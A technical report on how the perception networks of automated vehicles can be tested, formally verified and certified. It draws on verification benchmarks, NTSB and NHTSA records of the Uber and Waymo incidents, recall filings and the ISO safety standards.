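| Heavy cloud, rain and fog, low sun, tree partly hiding the sign | 0.70 | 8 m |

At 30 miles per hour, a car covers 12.5 metres in less than a second. If it recognised the sign only at that distance, it would reach the sign before the assumed one-second reaction time was over.

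Vassilev and colleagues emphasise the effect of combined conditions, but the table gives only limited support for it. The ambulance alone caused a failure on a clear day, and adding rain, fog and darkness delayed recognition by only another metre or two. The altered sign also caused a failure by itself. Testing one attribute at a time would have caught both problems. To show that a combination is itself dangerous, a tester needs cases where the system passes under each condition alone but fails under both together.

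The team see testing every combination as a basic limitation of their design, because it prevented them from adding more attributes or using finer steps. They suggest random sampling, or a search that concentrates on the conditions where the detectors do badly. For the first set of experiments, a design that covered only pairs of attribute values would have needed at least 12 tests instead of 972. CARLA's simplified weather and lack of motion blur also limit how far the figures apply to real cameras.

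Two drives in a real test car gave a rough check. A human drove, and a person stood partly in front of the sign. At 25 miles per hour, the detectors' average confidence was about zero at the stopping distance of 19 metres and passed 0.75 only at about 13 metres. All five detectors missed the sign at 19 metres, so a monitor that checked only for disagreement between them would have raised no alarm there.

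At 10 miles per hour, the car needed 6 metres to stop, and the detectors had recognised the sign by the time it was 28 metres away. But the average confidence fell from 0.85 to 0.15 at about 10 metres and recovered only at about 7 metres. A test with one image from 20 metres away and another from 6 metres away would have recorded two passes and missed the drop.

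## What can be proved about a perception network

Testing cannot cover every image a perception network will receive on the road. A formal proof covers every input in a defined set, including untested ones. Its value to a certifier depends on which inputs the set contains and what the proof establishes about them.

### A proof about one image

Most proofs about image networks concern local robustness. Take an image x₀ and a small limit ε. The network is locally robust at x₀ if it gives the same answer for every image x in which

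|xᵢ − x₀ᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel value i.

If ε is one brightness level out of 255, most of the 6.2 million numbers in the camera frame from the crossing can stay the same or go up or down by one level. That allows roughly 3 to the power of 6.2 million images, too many to test.

These images still show nearly the same scene. If a pedestrian in a dark coat moves sideways by one pixel, the pixels along the edge of the coat change from coat to pale road, perhaps by 100 levels, which puts the next frame outside the set.

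Local robustness also requires only that the network's answers for nearby images match its answer for x₀, which may be wrong. A network that misses the pedestrian in x₀ can be proved locally robust if it also misses them in every nearby image, and a network that never reports a pedestrian is locally robust for every image. To prove that a network detects every pedestrian, a verifier would need a formula that defines which images contain one, and no such formula exists.

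### Bounds through two neurons

Verification tools work out how far a network's output can move when its inputs vary. Suppose a tiny network receives two pixel values, x₁ = 0.5 and x₂ = 0.3, and each can vary by 0.2. It computes

a = x₁ + x₂, b = x₁ − x₂, and y = ReLU(a) − ReLU(b),

and it reports a pedestrian if the score y is above 0.15. For the original image, y is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. The simplest method, interval propagation, carries a lowest and a highest value through each step:

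1. x₁ lies between 0.3 and 0.7, and x₂ between 0.1 and 0.5.
2. So a lies between 0.4 and 1.2, and b between −0.2 and 0.6.
3. ReLU leaves a unchanged and raises the lower limit of b to 0.
4. So y lies between 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2 and 1.2 − 0 = 1.2.

The lower limit is below 0.15, so the proof fails. But y can never be −0.2, because x₁ would have to be 0.3 in the first neuron and 0.7 in the second. The intervals allow this value because they are calculated without the constraint that both neurons share the same input.

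Linear bound propagation keeps track of the shared inputs. Between −0.2 and 0.6, ReLU(b) never rises above the straight line 0.75b + 0.15. Therefore

y ≥ a − 0.75b − 0.15 = 0.25x₁ + 1.75x₂ − 0.15 ≥ 0.1.

This bound is tighter but still too low. The remaining slack comes from the second neuron, which is on for some inputs and off for others, so the tool splits the problem into those two cases. If b is negative, y equals a and is at least 0.4. If b is zero or more, y equals 2x₂ and is at least 0.2. Both bounds are above 0.15, which completes the proof.

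The true range of y is 0.2 to 1.0, so the interval method's range is 1.75 times as wide as it should be. If each of ten layers widened the range by that factor, the final range would be about 270 times too wide. Splitting removes the excess width, but each split can double the number of cases, and 30 undecided neurons can produce more than a billion cases. Tools therefore use branch and bound, which splits only the cases where the linear bounds are too weak.

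### What current tools can handle

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) compares 13 tools on standard problems with time limits. For each problem, a tool can prove the property, refute it with a counterexample or give no answer. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines linear bounds with branch and bound and runs on graphics processors. The table gives its results on some of the benchmarks, none of which uses a network from a road vehicle in service.

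| Networks | Parameters | Problems | Proved | Refuted | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance, five inputs | 13,000 | 186 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Indoor object recognition under camera movement | 0.5–7.4 million | 100 | 93 | 6 | 1 |
| Traffic-sign classifiers | 0.9–1.8 million | 45 | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| CIFAR-100 photo classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | 200 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
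| VGG16 photo classifier | 138 million | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |

The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. α,β-CROWN solved every problem for VGG16, the largest network, but some of those problems let only a single pixel change. The transformers are about 2,000 times smaller, but they contain operations that are harder to bound than ReLU. The proportion of problems proved also does not measure how often a network is robust, because several benchmarks exclude problems that were too easy.

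Of the networks in the table, the traffic-sign networks are the closest to those used in driving. Their weights are mostly restricted to +1 and −1, and the best of them classified 96% of German test signs correctly. Even so, no tool proved any of the 45 robustness properties, and α,β-CROWN found counterexamples to 36.

The competition also included a cut-down version of the object detector YOLOv2. In 66 of 72 cases, α,β-CROWN proved that at least one box would still detect the same object after any small change to the pixels. The images measured 52 by 52 pixels, so each contained about 1/770 as many numbers as the camera frame at the crossing.

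The indoor benchmark covers a physical change, camera movement, but the movements are tiny, such as a hundredth of a millimetre. At ten frames per second, a car travelling at 13 metres per second moves 1.3 metres between frames, which is 130,000 times as far.

Developers can train networks to be easier to verify, but this makes them somewhat less accurate. One such classifier in the competition assigned 57% of small photographs to the correct class out of ten. α,β-CROWN could prove that the classification was both correct and robust to changes of eight brightness levels for only 35% of the photographs.

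A certifier also has to trust the verification tool. Ladner and colleagues recorded one incorrect result from α,β-CROWN and 94 from NeuralSAT, which came fourth. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems, 77 more than the winner. The benchmark's creators had removed most images with known counterexamples, so this test could hardly have exposed a false proof. The organisers eventually want tools to produce proofs that a separate program can check. Rounding is another difficulty because many tools assume exact arithmetic, while the network runs at limited precision.

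### A steering rule for an Audi network

A more useful property for driving would be "if the road bends right, the network never steers far left", but nobody can write "the road bends right" as a condition on pixels. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2019) proposed learning that condition from examples in *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks*. They tried this on a network developed by Audi that takes camera images and outputs the next waypoint and the car's heading. The network was a backup for a conventional system that detects objects and lanes. The team analysed the network itself, not a vehicle in service.

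The method has five steps:

1. People label images for whether the road bends right.
2. The team trains a small detector to predict this label from the activations of a layer near the network's output. The detector is a kind of probe.
3. The team records the lowest and highest value of each activation in that layer over the training images. If one neuron's values run from −0.1 to 0.6, the proof assumes that it will stay in that range.
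4. A solver searches for any combination of activations within these ranges that makes the detector output "bends right" and the remaining layers output "far left". If none exists, the property holds for every image whose activations stay within the ranges and trigger the detector.
5. While the car is driving, a monitor checks each frame's activations and raises a warning if any of them leaves its range.

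The solver does not process the pixels or the earlier layers, so the size of the full network hardly matters. This is an assume-guarantee proof, meaning that its result holds if a stated assumption does. Here the assumption concerns activation ranges, and the monitor checks it.

Separate ranges for each neuron were often too loose, so Cheng and colleagues also recorded the differences between adjacent neurons in some cases. Suppose two neurons each vary between 0 and 1 but never differ by more than 0.1, and the steering output is the first minus the second. The separate ranges allow any steering value from −1 to 1, but recording the difference as well narrows this to −0.1 to 0.1.

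Cheng and colleagues used data from a stretch of the German A9 motorway to prove that the network could not suggest steering far left when the road bends right. They could not prove that it would never suggest going straight on at a right-hand bend, which is a more likely mistake. They suspected that a limitation of the network itself was the reason, but a failed proof does not confirm this, because the solver may have found activations that no real image produces.

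The monitor could also raise too many alarms to be practical. If it checked 500 neurons at ten frames per second, and each neuron independently left its range in one frame in 100,000, it would raise an alarm about every 20 seconds. Wider ranges would reduce the alarms but make the property harder to prove.

### When the detector misses a bend

The proof covers only images in which the learned detector reports a bend. The detector misses a right bend in some proportion γ of all images. Cheng and colleagues conclude that the guarantee holds with probability 1 − γ, provided that the network is also safe on the training images in which the detector misses the bend.

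This figure can be misleadingly high. Suppose the road bends right in 5% of images and the detector misses a fifth of those bends. Then γ is 1% and the guarantee is 99%, but the proof does not cover the missed bends. If the detector never reported a bend, the proof would be trivial, because the solver could find no activations that trigger the detector. The guarantee would still be 95%. A certifier should therefore ask for the miss rate among bends, 20% in the first example, as well as γ.

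False alarms do less harm. If the detector reports a bend on a straight road, the solver has to rule out steering far left there too, which makes the proof harder but doesn't invalidate it.

The miss rate has to come from labelled images of bends, so the rule of three still limits what a certifier can conclude.

The method also works only for features that the chosen layer represents well. A detector that Cheng and colleagues trained to recognise vehicles in adjacent lanes did little better than chance. They suggest that the last layers discard information irrelevant to the output. An earlier layer might still contain this information, but the solver would have more layers to analyse. An engineer could use probes to find the latest layer that still encodes the feature before attempting a proof.

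### Proving the loop instead of the network

A perception error is dangerous only if it makes the car do something dangerous. Another group of methods therefore proves properties of the closed loop, in which the network estimates the car's position, the controller steers, the car moves and the camera takes the next image.

*Formal Verification Techniques for Vision-Based Autonomous Systems* (Mitra, Păsăreanu and colleagues, 2025) surveys these methods, including perception contracts. A contract limits how far an estimate can be from the true value. Suppose a car has 0.8 metres of space on each side within its lane, and the controller keeps the estimated distance from the lane centre below 0.3 metres. If the estimate is never wrong by more than 0.4 metres, the true distance stays below 0.7 metres and the car stays in its lane.

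Engineers can prove the part about the controller by conventional methods. They can't prove the 0.4-metre limit from the network's weights alone, because the true position is not one of the network's inputs, so they have to check the limit against data. They can also start with a wide range of conditions and narrow it until the contract holds, as one group did to find safe lighting and sun angles for automated aircraft landing.

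In *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023) calculate the contract automatically. They model the controller and the vehicle as a finite set of states and check that the system is safe with perfect perception. They work backwards from the unsafe state to find every sequence of estimates that could lead there. Ruling out only those sequences gives the weakest assumption that keeps the system safe. The vehicle can monitor its estimates against a version of this assumption. That version has to be stricter because the vehicle has no access to its true position, so it may reject sequences that would have been safe.

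### Replacing the network with measured probabilities

A contract guarantees nothing if the network breaks it even occasionally. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (Watson, Alur and colleagues, 2025) instead calculates how often errors lead to an unsafe state. Its main case study is TaxiNet, a 24-layer network from an experimental Boeing system that keeps an aircraft on the centreline of a taxiway.

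The team divided the aircraft's position into five bands and its heading into three, which makes 15 states. A sixteenth state represents failure, meaning more than 8 metres from the centreline or more than 35 degrees off course. They counted how often TaxiNet gave each output in each state, separately for bright and dark images. TaxiNet got the heading band right in 91% of bright images but only 54% of dark ones. When the aircraft was on the centreline and pointing straight ahead in dark images, TaxiNet gave the correct output 499 times and wrongly reported a turn to one side 621 times.

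Dividing these counts by their totals gives α(y | s), the probability of output y in state s. The chance of moving from state s to state s′ in one time step is then

P(s, s′) = Σ α(y | s), summed over every output y that makes the controller move the aircraft from s to s′.

Repeating this calculation for 20 steps gives the chance of failure in one scenario, such as taxiing in bright light. The next scenario starts with the final state probabilities of the previous one. The table gives the highest chance of failure over two scenarios when the aircraft has at least a 90% chance of starting in the stated position.

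| Lighting in the two scenarios | Starts centred and straight | Starts far to the right |
|---|---|---|
| Bright, then bright | 3.0% | 21.5% |
| Bright, then dark | 32.3% | 45.2% |
| Dark, then bright | 36.8% | 45.5% |
| Dark, then dark | 55.1% | 61.3% |
| All images pooled | 30.7% | 39.9% |

Pooling the images gives a failure rate of about 31% from a centred start, which is ten times too high for bright light and far too low for darkness.

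The method can also cover sequences of unknown length. If the chance of failure in each scenario is at most ε, and the conditions needed for that limit still hold at the end of each scenario, the chance of failure over k scenarios is at most 1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ. In bright light, with ε = 0.01, the limit is 9.6% over ten scenarios. For any mixture of bright and dark, the team proved the rule with ε = 0.306. The limit is then 84% after five scenarios, which is valid but too high to be of much use.

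The second case study is a simulated model race car with a small lidar network. The car was much worse at left turns than right turns, with failure rates of up to 33.8% over four left turns and 6.9% over four right turns from a good start. Testing only on a clockwise track would have missed this weakness.

The calculation needs only the network's outputs, so it works for a network of any size. But it assumes that the output probabilities depend only on the current state and lighting, and that they are the same in use as in the test images. Rain on the lens would change these probabilities. So would an error that persists because successive frames look alike. Suppose a network is wrong 10% of the time and the vehicle leaves its lane after five wrong estimates in a row. The chance that a given run of five estimates is all wrong is 1 in 100,000 if the errors are independent, but 1 in 10 if an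 error always lasts for the whole approach.

Watson and colleagues advise readers to take the high failure rates "with a grain of salt", because both case studies use simplified models. The calculation also treats the probabilities as exact, although they come from limited samples. Earlier work on TaxiNet added confidence intervals, which a certifier would need for rare and dangerous states.

### Requirements in human concepts

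Cheng and colleagues need labelled images for every property. Mangal, Narodytska and colleagues (2024), in *Concept-based Analysis of Neural Networks via Vision-Language Models*, let engineers write requirements in words instead. An example is

if the output is "truck", then "wheels" is stronger than "ears".

The method defines each concept using CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions. Captions such as "a photo of a metallic object" give each concept a direction in CLIP's activation space. A learned mapping converts the activations of the network under inspection into CLIP's. The strength of a concept is the cosine between the converted activations and the concept's direction.

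The network they inspected was ResNet18, a research classifier that sorts photographs into ten classes, including cars and trucks. Let w be its activations just before the final layer, and let z = Mw + d be the converted version. The cosines for "wheels" and "ears" both divide by the length of z, so this length cancels when the solver compares them, leaving a comparison that is linear in w. The class scores are also linear in w, so a standard solver can search for activations that produce "truck" with "ears" at least as strong as "wheels". Each search took no more than a few seconds.

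As in the Audi study, the search covers only a range of activations taken from sample images. The proof also depends on whether CLIP's directions and the learned mapping match what people mean by the words. The mapping reproduced about 79% of the variance in CLIP's activations on test images. Mangal and colleagues tried to prove only requirements that held for more than 95% of the training images, because the others might reflect a poor concept direction.

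This form of requirement checks the reasons for an output, so it cannot reveal a missed object. For example, "if the output is pedestrian, then 'person' is stronger than 'painted stripes'" would not apply to a pedestrian the network failed to report. The language also allows the reverse form, such as "if the image contains legs and arms, then the output is pedestrian". This resembles the body-part rule that Schwalbe and colleagues used to flag missed people in individual images, but a proof would apply it to a whole range of activations. The proof would still not cover people whose legs and arms the concept directions do not detect.

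| Method | Where the requirement gets its meaning | What the proof covers | What engineers must still measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues | Images that people have labelled | The last layers, for activations in the monitored range | How often the detector misses the property |
| Mangal and colleagues | Captions and CLIP | The last layer, for activations in a range from sample images | Whether the concept directions match the words |
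| Watson and colleagues | Physical position and heading | The controller and vehicle model, with fixed output probabilities | Whether those probabilities hold in use |

Watson and colleagues' requirement is the easiest to check, because a survey instrument can measure a vehicle's distance from a centreline. It is also the only one of the three that concerns what the vehicle does. The other two are more informative about why a network gives an output, which could help an engineer correct it.

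All three results apply to one trained version of the network. Mitra and colleagues list transferring proofs from one version of a network to the next as an open problem, with only preliminary work so far.

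## What can be learned about vehicles already on the road

Probes, activation patching and most proofs need the network's weights, which usually only the maker has for a vehicle in service. Everyone else has to work from the car's behaviour and from documents.

### Who can see what

| Who | What they can examine | What they can learn about features |
|---|---|---|
| Maker | Weights, activations, training data and driving logs | Representation, importance and independence, by any of the methods above |
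| Regulator or crash investigator | Documents, video and recorded outputs from the maker | What the system reported at each moment, and the maker's explanation |
| Researcher with a car | What the car displays or does when the scene changes | Which visible cues affect its behaviour |
| Public | Crash reports and recall filings | Which kinds of behaviour went wrong |

Makers must report certain crashes to NHTSA, but the public versions of these reports are brief. Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* is a copy of one about a Waymo car that hit a utility pole. It gives the car's speed (8 mph), its direction and the point of contact, with the street names removed. Such reports can still lead to investigations. NHTSA opened one after Waymo reported in January 2026 that a car had struck a child near a school in Santa Monica. The child had run out from behind a double-parked SUV and had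 minor injuries.

A regulator can demand much more. In *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), a letter to Waymo about stopped school buses, NHTSA asks for video of every incident alongside renderings of the car's planned path and the paths it predicted for others. Waymo must also briefly explain each decision and, if the video does not make the behaviour clear, add views of the perception or planning elements that influenced it. NHTSA also asks how Waymo detects and classifies stopped school buses and how often each vehicle has encountered one. Failing to answer can cost Waymo up to $27,874 per violation per day, to a maximum of about $139 million.

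The letter's request for elements that influenced a decision is close to a question about feature importance. But a maker could answer it with a picture of the perception component's output, such as a box labelled "school bus", which does not show why the network chose that label. None of the letter's twelve requests is specifically for weights or activations.

Makers have published little about what their own networks have learned. An early example came from Nvidia, which supplies computers for driving systems. Its research network PilotNet steered a test car from camera images. In *Explaining How a Deep Neural Network Trained with End-to-End Learning...* (2017), Bojarski, Yeres and colleagues mapped the pixels that most influenced the steering. The maps highlighted lane markings, road edges and other cars. To check the maps, the team shifted parts of the images sideways. Shifting the highlighted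 regions changed the steering almost as much as shifting the whole image, while shifting only the background had much less effect.

Cheng and colleagues analysed another network from a carmaker, Audi's backup network. Waymo has released driving data but not the networks in its cars.

The main exception is openpilot, driver-assistance software from comma.ai that owners can add to many ordinary cars. The company publishes its trained driving model as well as the code, so anyone can run the model on edited images, train probes on its activations or patch the activations. The results would apply to a product that people use on public roads, but they would reveal little about robotaxis because a driver has to supervise openpilot at all times. An inspector would also have to repeat the work whenever comma.ai released a new model.

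### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a modified Volvo running developmental software with a human operator supervising, and was not in commercial service. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) obtained the car's logs from Uber. Its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), reconstructs the software's output second by second.

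| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (from radar) | None |
| 5.2 | Other (from lidar, as in all later rows) | Static |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Static |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and other | Alternating between static and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Static |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
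| 1.5 | Other | Static, partly in the car's path |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Along the car's own lane |

The sensors detected the woman in time, and the system tracked her until the crash. The perception error was in the classification, which kept changing and was never "pedestrian".

A second fault, in tracking and prediction, made the first much worse. Whenever the classification changed, the software stopped using the object's earlier positions to predict its path. It gave vehicles and bicycles a default goal, such as following their lane, and treated an "other" object as stationary. The software therefore repeatedly treated a person walking steadily across the road as a new object with no history. If it had kept her earlier positions, it could have estimated her sideways movement even with the wrong label. Uber later changed the software to keep earlier positions, which helps whether or not the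 classifier is right.

The planner caused further delay. At 1.2 seconds the software identified an emergency but then withheld braking for one second, a pause Uber had added because it was concerned about false alarms. After that, the software was designed not to brake hard if doing so could no longer prevent the collision.

The software could brake at up to 7 metres per second squared, with deceleration building up at 5 metres per second cubed, so the car needed about 42 metres to stop from its recorded speed of 44.6 mph. At 2.5 seconds it was about 48 metres away, and a correct prediction then would have left just enough room. At 1.2 seconds it was 22 metres away, too close to stop.

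The car had a lidar, eight radars and eleven cameras, but the software fused their data into one classification, so in effect it had a single perception channel. Volvo's own automatic braking could have served as a second channel, but Uber had disabled it during automated driving. The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road because she was distracted by her phone, and it listed Uber's poor safety management among the contributing factors.

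The investigators wrote that the system never classified the woman as a pedestrian because she was away from a crosswalk and the design did not consider jaywalkers. They did not identify a learned feature, so engineers could have written a rule linking pedestrians to crosswalks, or a network could have learned to rely on crosswalks, like the detector that depends on painted stripes. The investigators' explanation is also hard to reconcile with another passage, which says the software could predict a crossing path for someone it consistently classified as a pedestrian away from a crosswalk. Uber could have tested the explanation by replaying the sensor data with a crosswalk added to the map and checking whether the label changed.

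### A utility pole with a low damage score

On 21 May 2024, a driverless Waymo car hit a wooden utility pole while pulling over in an alley in Phoenix. Nobody was hurt. Waymo recalled the software and map on 672 vehicles. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024) lists four conditions that all had to hold for such a collision:

1. The pole stood within the road's boundaries, and the map showed no hard edge between it and the drivable surface.
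2. The perception system gave the pole a low damage score.
3. The pole was in the car's intended path.
4. Nothing else near the pole would have made the car steer clear.

Only the second condition concerns perception. The filing does not define the damage score, but it presumably estimates how much harm hitting an object would do, so that the car doesn't brake hard for a plastic bag. Since the system gave the pole a score, it must have detected the pole and misjudged it.

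The filing lists the cause as "not reported". It does not specify whether a network learned the score, or whether the pole's thinness, material or position in an alley lowered the score. It therefore identifies no learned feature that an outsider could look for in another network. Waymo's remedy was to make the software respond better to poles and to add hard edges next to them on the map. The map change protects the car even if the score is still wrong.

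The fourth condition shows how testing could have missed the fault. A car might pass many poles safely because it was avoiding the rubbish bins beside them, just as a model can stop at red lights only because another car is waiting. *The Waymo Utility Pole Crash* (2024), a post on an autonomous vehicle safety blog, suggests that the car would have managed the alley in normal driving and that pulling over exposed the problem. It also notes that Waymo had not explained how the low score got through peer review, simulation and road testing.

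### School buses

In autumn 2025, Waymo robotaxis repeatedly passed school buses that had stopped with their red lights flashing or stop arms extended. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which covers 3,067 vehicles, describes cars that were stopping or had stopped for a bus and then drove on too early. By this account, perception had worked well enough for the cars to yield.

The filing attributes the fault to prediction and planning. Waymo had designed its cars to avoid holding up priority vehicles, including school buses. A software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the system predicted other road users' intentions. Using the new predictions, the system sometimes calculated that the car was in the way of a school bus or another priority vehicle, and drove on. Waymo does not disclose whether the prediction method was a neural network, and the filing does not identify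 any learned feature.

The rule about priority vehicles predated the August release and had not caused this behaviour before. A change to one part of the software made another part dangerous, which is a good reason to be cautious about counting miles from earlier releases. Waymo installed a fix on all affected cars between 5 and 17 November. It knew of 12 related traffic citations and no collisions.

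A later incident had a different immediate cause. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account. On 12 January 2026, two months after the fix, a robotaxi in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus. It sent a remote agent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The agent wrongly answered no, and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five other vehicles also passed the bus.

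The question about perception does not prove that the perception component was wrong. The network's output may have been uncertain, or the network may have recognised the signals while a separate rule required confirmation. A log of the network's output before and after the agent's reply would help distinguish these cases.

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, a review of whether a remedy worked, covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles. *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), from the news site Bot Mutiny, quotes the agency's filing. The query will assess the software fix and the causes of the school bus incidents that came after it. It is not a finding against Waymo.

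The fix may have had some effect even though most incidents came after it. The faulty release was in wide use for only about nine weeks before Waymo finished replacing it, while almost a year passed between the fix and the query. If the fix had halved the weekly rate, and NHTSA had counted incidents for even 20 weeks afterwards, slightly more than half would still have come after the fix. But the later incidents show that the problem continued, and some may have had other causes, as in Austin. According to *Waymo under NHTSA recall query for school bus* (Wilson, 2026), Waymo reports no school-bus citations since March 2026, although schools were closed for part of that time.

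### Waymo's other recalls in 2026

Four more recalls in 2026 concerned how Waymo's cars respond to unusual conditions. The table lists the cars' behaviour separately from any perception fault mentioned in the public descriptions.

| Recall | Behaviour | Stated perception fault |
|---|---|---|
| Flooded roads, May | Slowed but might not stop for a flooded lane | None; the car had detected the flooding |
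| Construction zones, July | Entered freeway construction zones at speed | Failure to recognise the zone, as one possible cause |
| Closed freeway lanes, November | Entered closed lanes and kept driving | Not stated |
| Police hand signals, November | Stopped for a signal but might not stay stopped | Not stated |

Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), on flooding, is the clearest about where the failure occurred, because the car slowed when it detected the water. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) is much less clear, because it attributes the construction-zone incidents to giving priority to other hazards "and/or" failing to recognise the zone, which does not separate planning failures from perception failures.

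The chronology in the construction-zone filing contains the most direct description of a perception fault in any of these filings. In six events in Phoenix in April 2026, cars "did not recognize" ramp-closure signs and drove past them. The chronology does not specify what about the signs the network missed. In May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed lanes. Waymo's remedy both improved recognition of construction zones and gave them higher priority, so its success or failure could not show whether poor recognition or low priority had mattered more.

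All driverless cars had that software by 29 June. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight further closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, with no collisions or injuries. California barred the cars from its freeways, and Waymo then stopped freeway trips nationwide. The November recalls each cover 4,488 vehicles. Waymo had fixed the hand-signal problem before it filed the recall, but at the end of the month it was still working on a final remedy for closed lanes.

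The public accounts of the November recalls do not establish a perception fault. A car that entered a closed lane may have failed to detect the cones, or detected them and driven on. A car that stopped for a police officer before driving on responded to something, but perhaps not to the officer's gesture. It may then have lost sight of the officer, failed to retain the signal or misjudged when to go. Hogan, in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, blames the social side of driving, in which people read one another's intentions, but gives no technical evidence of how the software failed.

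### Testing a car from the outside

Researchers can buy or rent a car, change what is in front of it and record how it responds. Tests of this kind found that reflective clothing kept some braking systems from detecting a dummy.

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025) tested sign recognition in commercial cars in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, a paper for the NDSS security conference. They used altered signs that had misled research models in earlier studies. Some of these worked every time against particular functions of particular cars, but overall they were much less successful than the earlier studies suggested. A weakness in a research network is therefore a reason to test commercial systems for it, but it doesn't show that they share it.

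One likely reason for the difference is that many of the commercial systems seemed to keep a recognised sign in memory until the car had passed its location. Such a system needs to recognise a real sign only once. If it had a 20% chance of doing so in each of 30 independent frames, the chance of at least one success would be 1 − 0.8³⁰, or 99.9%. Memory also makes brief errors last longer. With a 1% chance of a false recognition in each frame, the chance of at least one in 30 frames is 26%. Successive frames resemble one another, so both figures would be lower in practice.

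Uber's software had the opposite problem in Tempe, where it discarded useful history each time it assigned a new label. Memory also limits what a tester can learn from a dashboard display. If the display keeps showing a speed-limit sign while a van hides the real one, the tester cannot tell whether the network still detects the sign or the software is repeating an earlier result.

In *Phantom of the ADAS* (2020), another black-box study, Nassi and colleagues showed that two commercial driver-assistance systems, from Tesla and Mobileye, could mistake a briefly shown flat image for a real object. The systems evidently did not require an object to have depth or to stay in view for long. The study tested the versions on sale at the time, and later software may behave differently.

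### What the fleet safety record shows

The largest body of evidence about vehicles in service is their crash record. Waymo analyzed more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026 and found 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have had, as Fortune reported in November 2026. Rivers cites the company's figure of 95% fewer serious crashes. The analysis is Waymo's own, but a difference this large over so many miles is strong evidence that the cars are safer on average on the roads where they operate.

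A dangerous kind of scene may barely affect a fleet's average crash rate if it is rare enough. Suppose one mile in 10,000 passes through such scenes, and the cars crash there at 100 times the average human rate. Those miles would add 0.0001 × 100, or 1%, of the human rate to the fleet's overall crash rate. The fleet's rate would then be 82% lower than the human rate, compared with 83% if the scenes posed no risk.

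A clean record in the rare scenes would also not show that the vehicles are safe in them. If such scenes make up one mile in 10,000, they account for about 27,000 of Waymo's miles. With no injury crashes in that distance, the rule of three would give an upper bound of about one per 9,000 miles, roughly 140 times the human injury rate that Kalra and Paddock used. New scenes can also arise on familiar roads. Uber's test cars had driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times before the fatal crash.

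Waymo reported no collisions from the school-bus fault or the autumn closed-lane incidents, so neither worsened its crash record. But a large fleet helps reveal such failures. When NHTSA opened its school-bus investigation in October 2025 after a single incident, Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week, and the agency judged it likely that similar incidents had already happened.

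For rare scenes, failures per encounter are more informative than failures per mile. The 12 school-bus citations fell within about seven weeks, or roughly one per 1.2 million miles at that pace. If the cars met a stopped school bus once every 5,000 miles, this would be one citation per 240 encounters. Citations also exclude any violation that nobody recorded. The true number of encounters is not public, but NHTSA has requested it from Waymo.

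## How evidence about features enters certification

A certifier usually has to judge a vehicle from its safety case, before a large fleet is on the road. Evidence about features could enter that case because a rule requires it, or because a developer or assessor uses it to strengthen or challenge a step in the argument.

### What the standards require

In ISO documents, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" marks a recommendation. An annex labelled "informative" sets no requirements. The documents are voluntary unless a law or contract makes them binding.

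Under ISO 26262, which deals with malfunctions, engineers set the integrity level by grading each hazard on how badly it could hurt someone, how often the situation arises and how easily a driver could regain control. ISO 21448 deals with hazards that arise without a malfunction, such as a missed pedestrian. Under this standard, the developer tests known hazardous scenarios, searches for unknown ones and assesses whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

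ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 can require different safety work for the same component. In *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features*, Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues (2026), engineers at the chip maker Qualcomm, describe a hands-off driving function that mistakes an ordinary road for the motorway beside it. Under ISO 26262, the hazard needs only quality management, partly because a driver is supervising. Under ISO 21448, it still needs an assessment of the remaining risk, because someone could be hurt and the driver might not regain control in time. The engineers warn that developers often treat the ISO 26262 result as a reason to skip the ISO 21448 assessment.

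ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), adds requirements for AI to those of the other two. It covers AI in series-production road vehicles other than mopeds. It concentrates on machine learning but does not cover particular methods, such as deep neural networks, in detail. It is a publicly available specification, which is less settled than a full international standard, and ISO has already listed it for revision.

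The most useful public account of its requirements is a worked example for the British standards body BSI. Hawkins (2025), in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, lists "shall" requirements for each phase of development. Several come close to the subject of features:

- Developers must trace each refined safety requirement either to a requirement from the wider system, an assumption or a critical scenario, or to the possible causes of poor performance.
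- They must analyse the safety of the AI system's outputs and, "where reasonably practicable", of its architectural elements.
- They must analyse the datasets for gaps that could lead to a breach of a safety requirement.
- Verification must provide "confidence in the absence of unintended functionality and properties".

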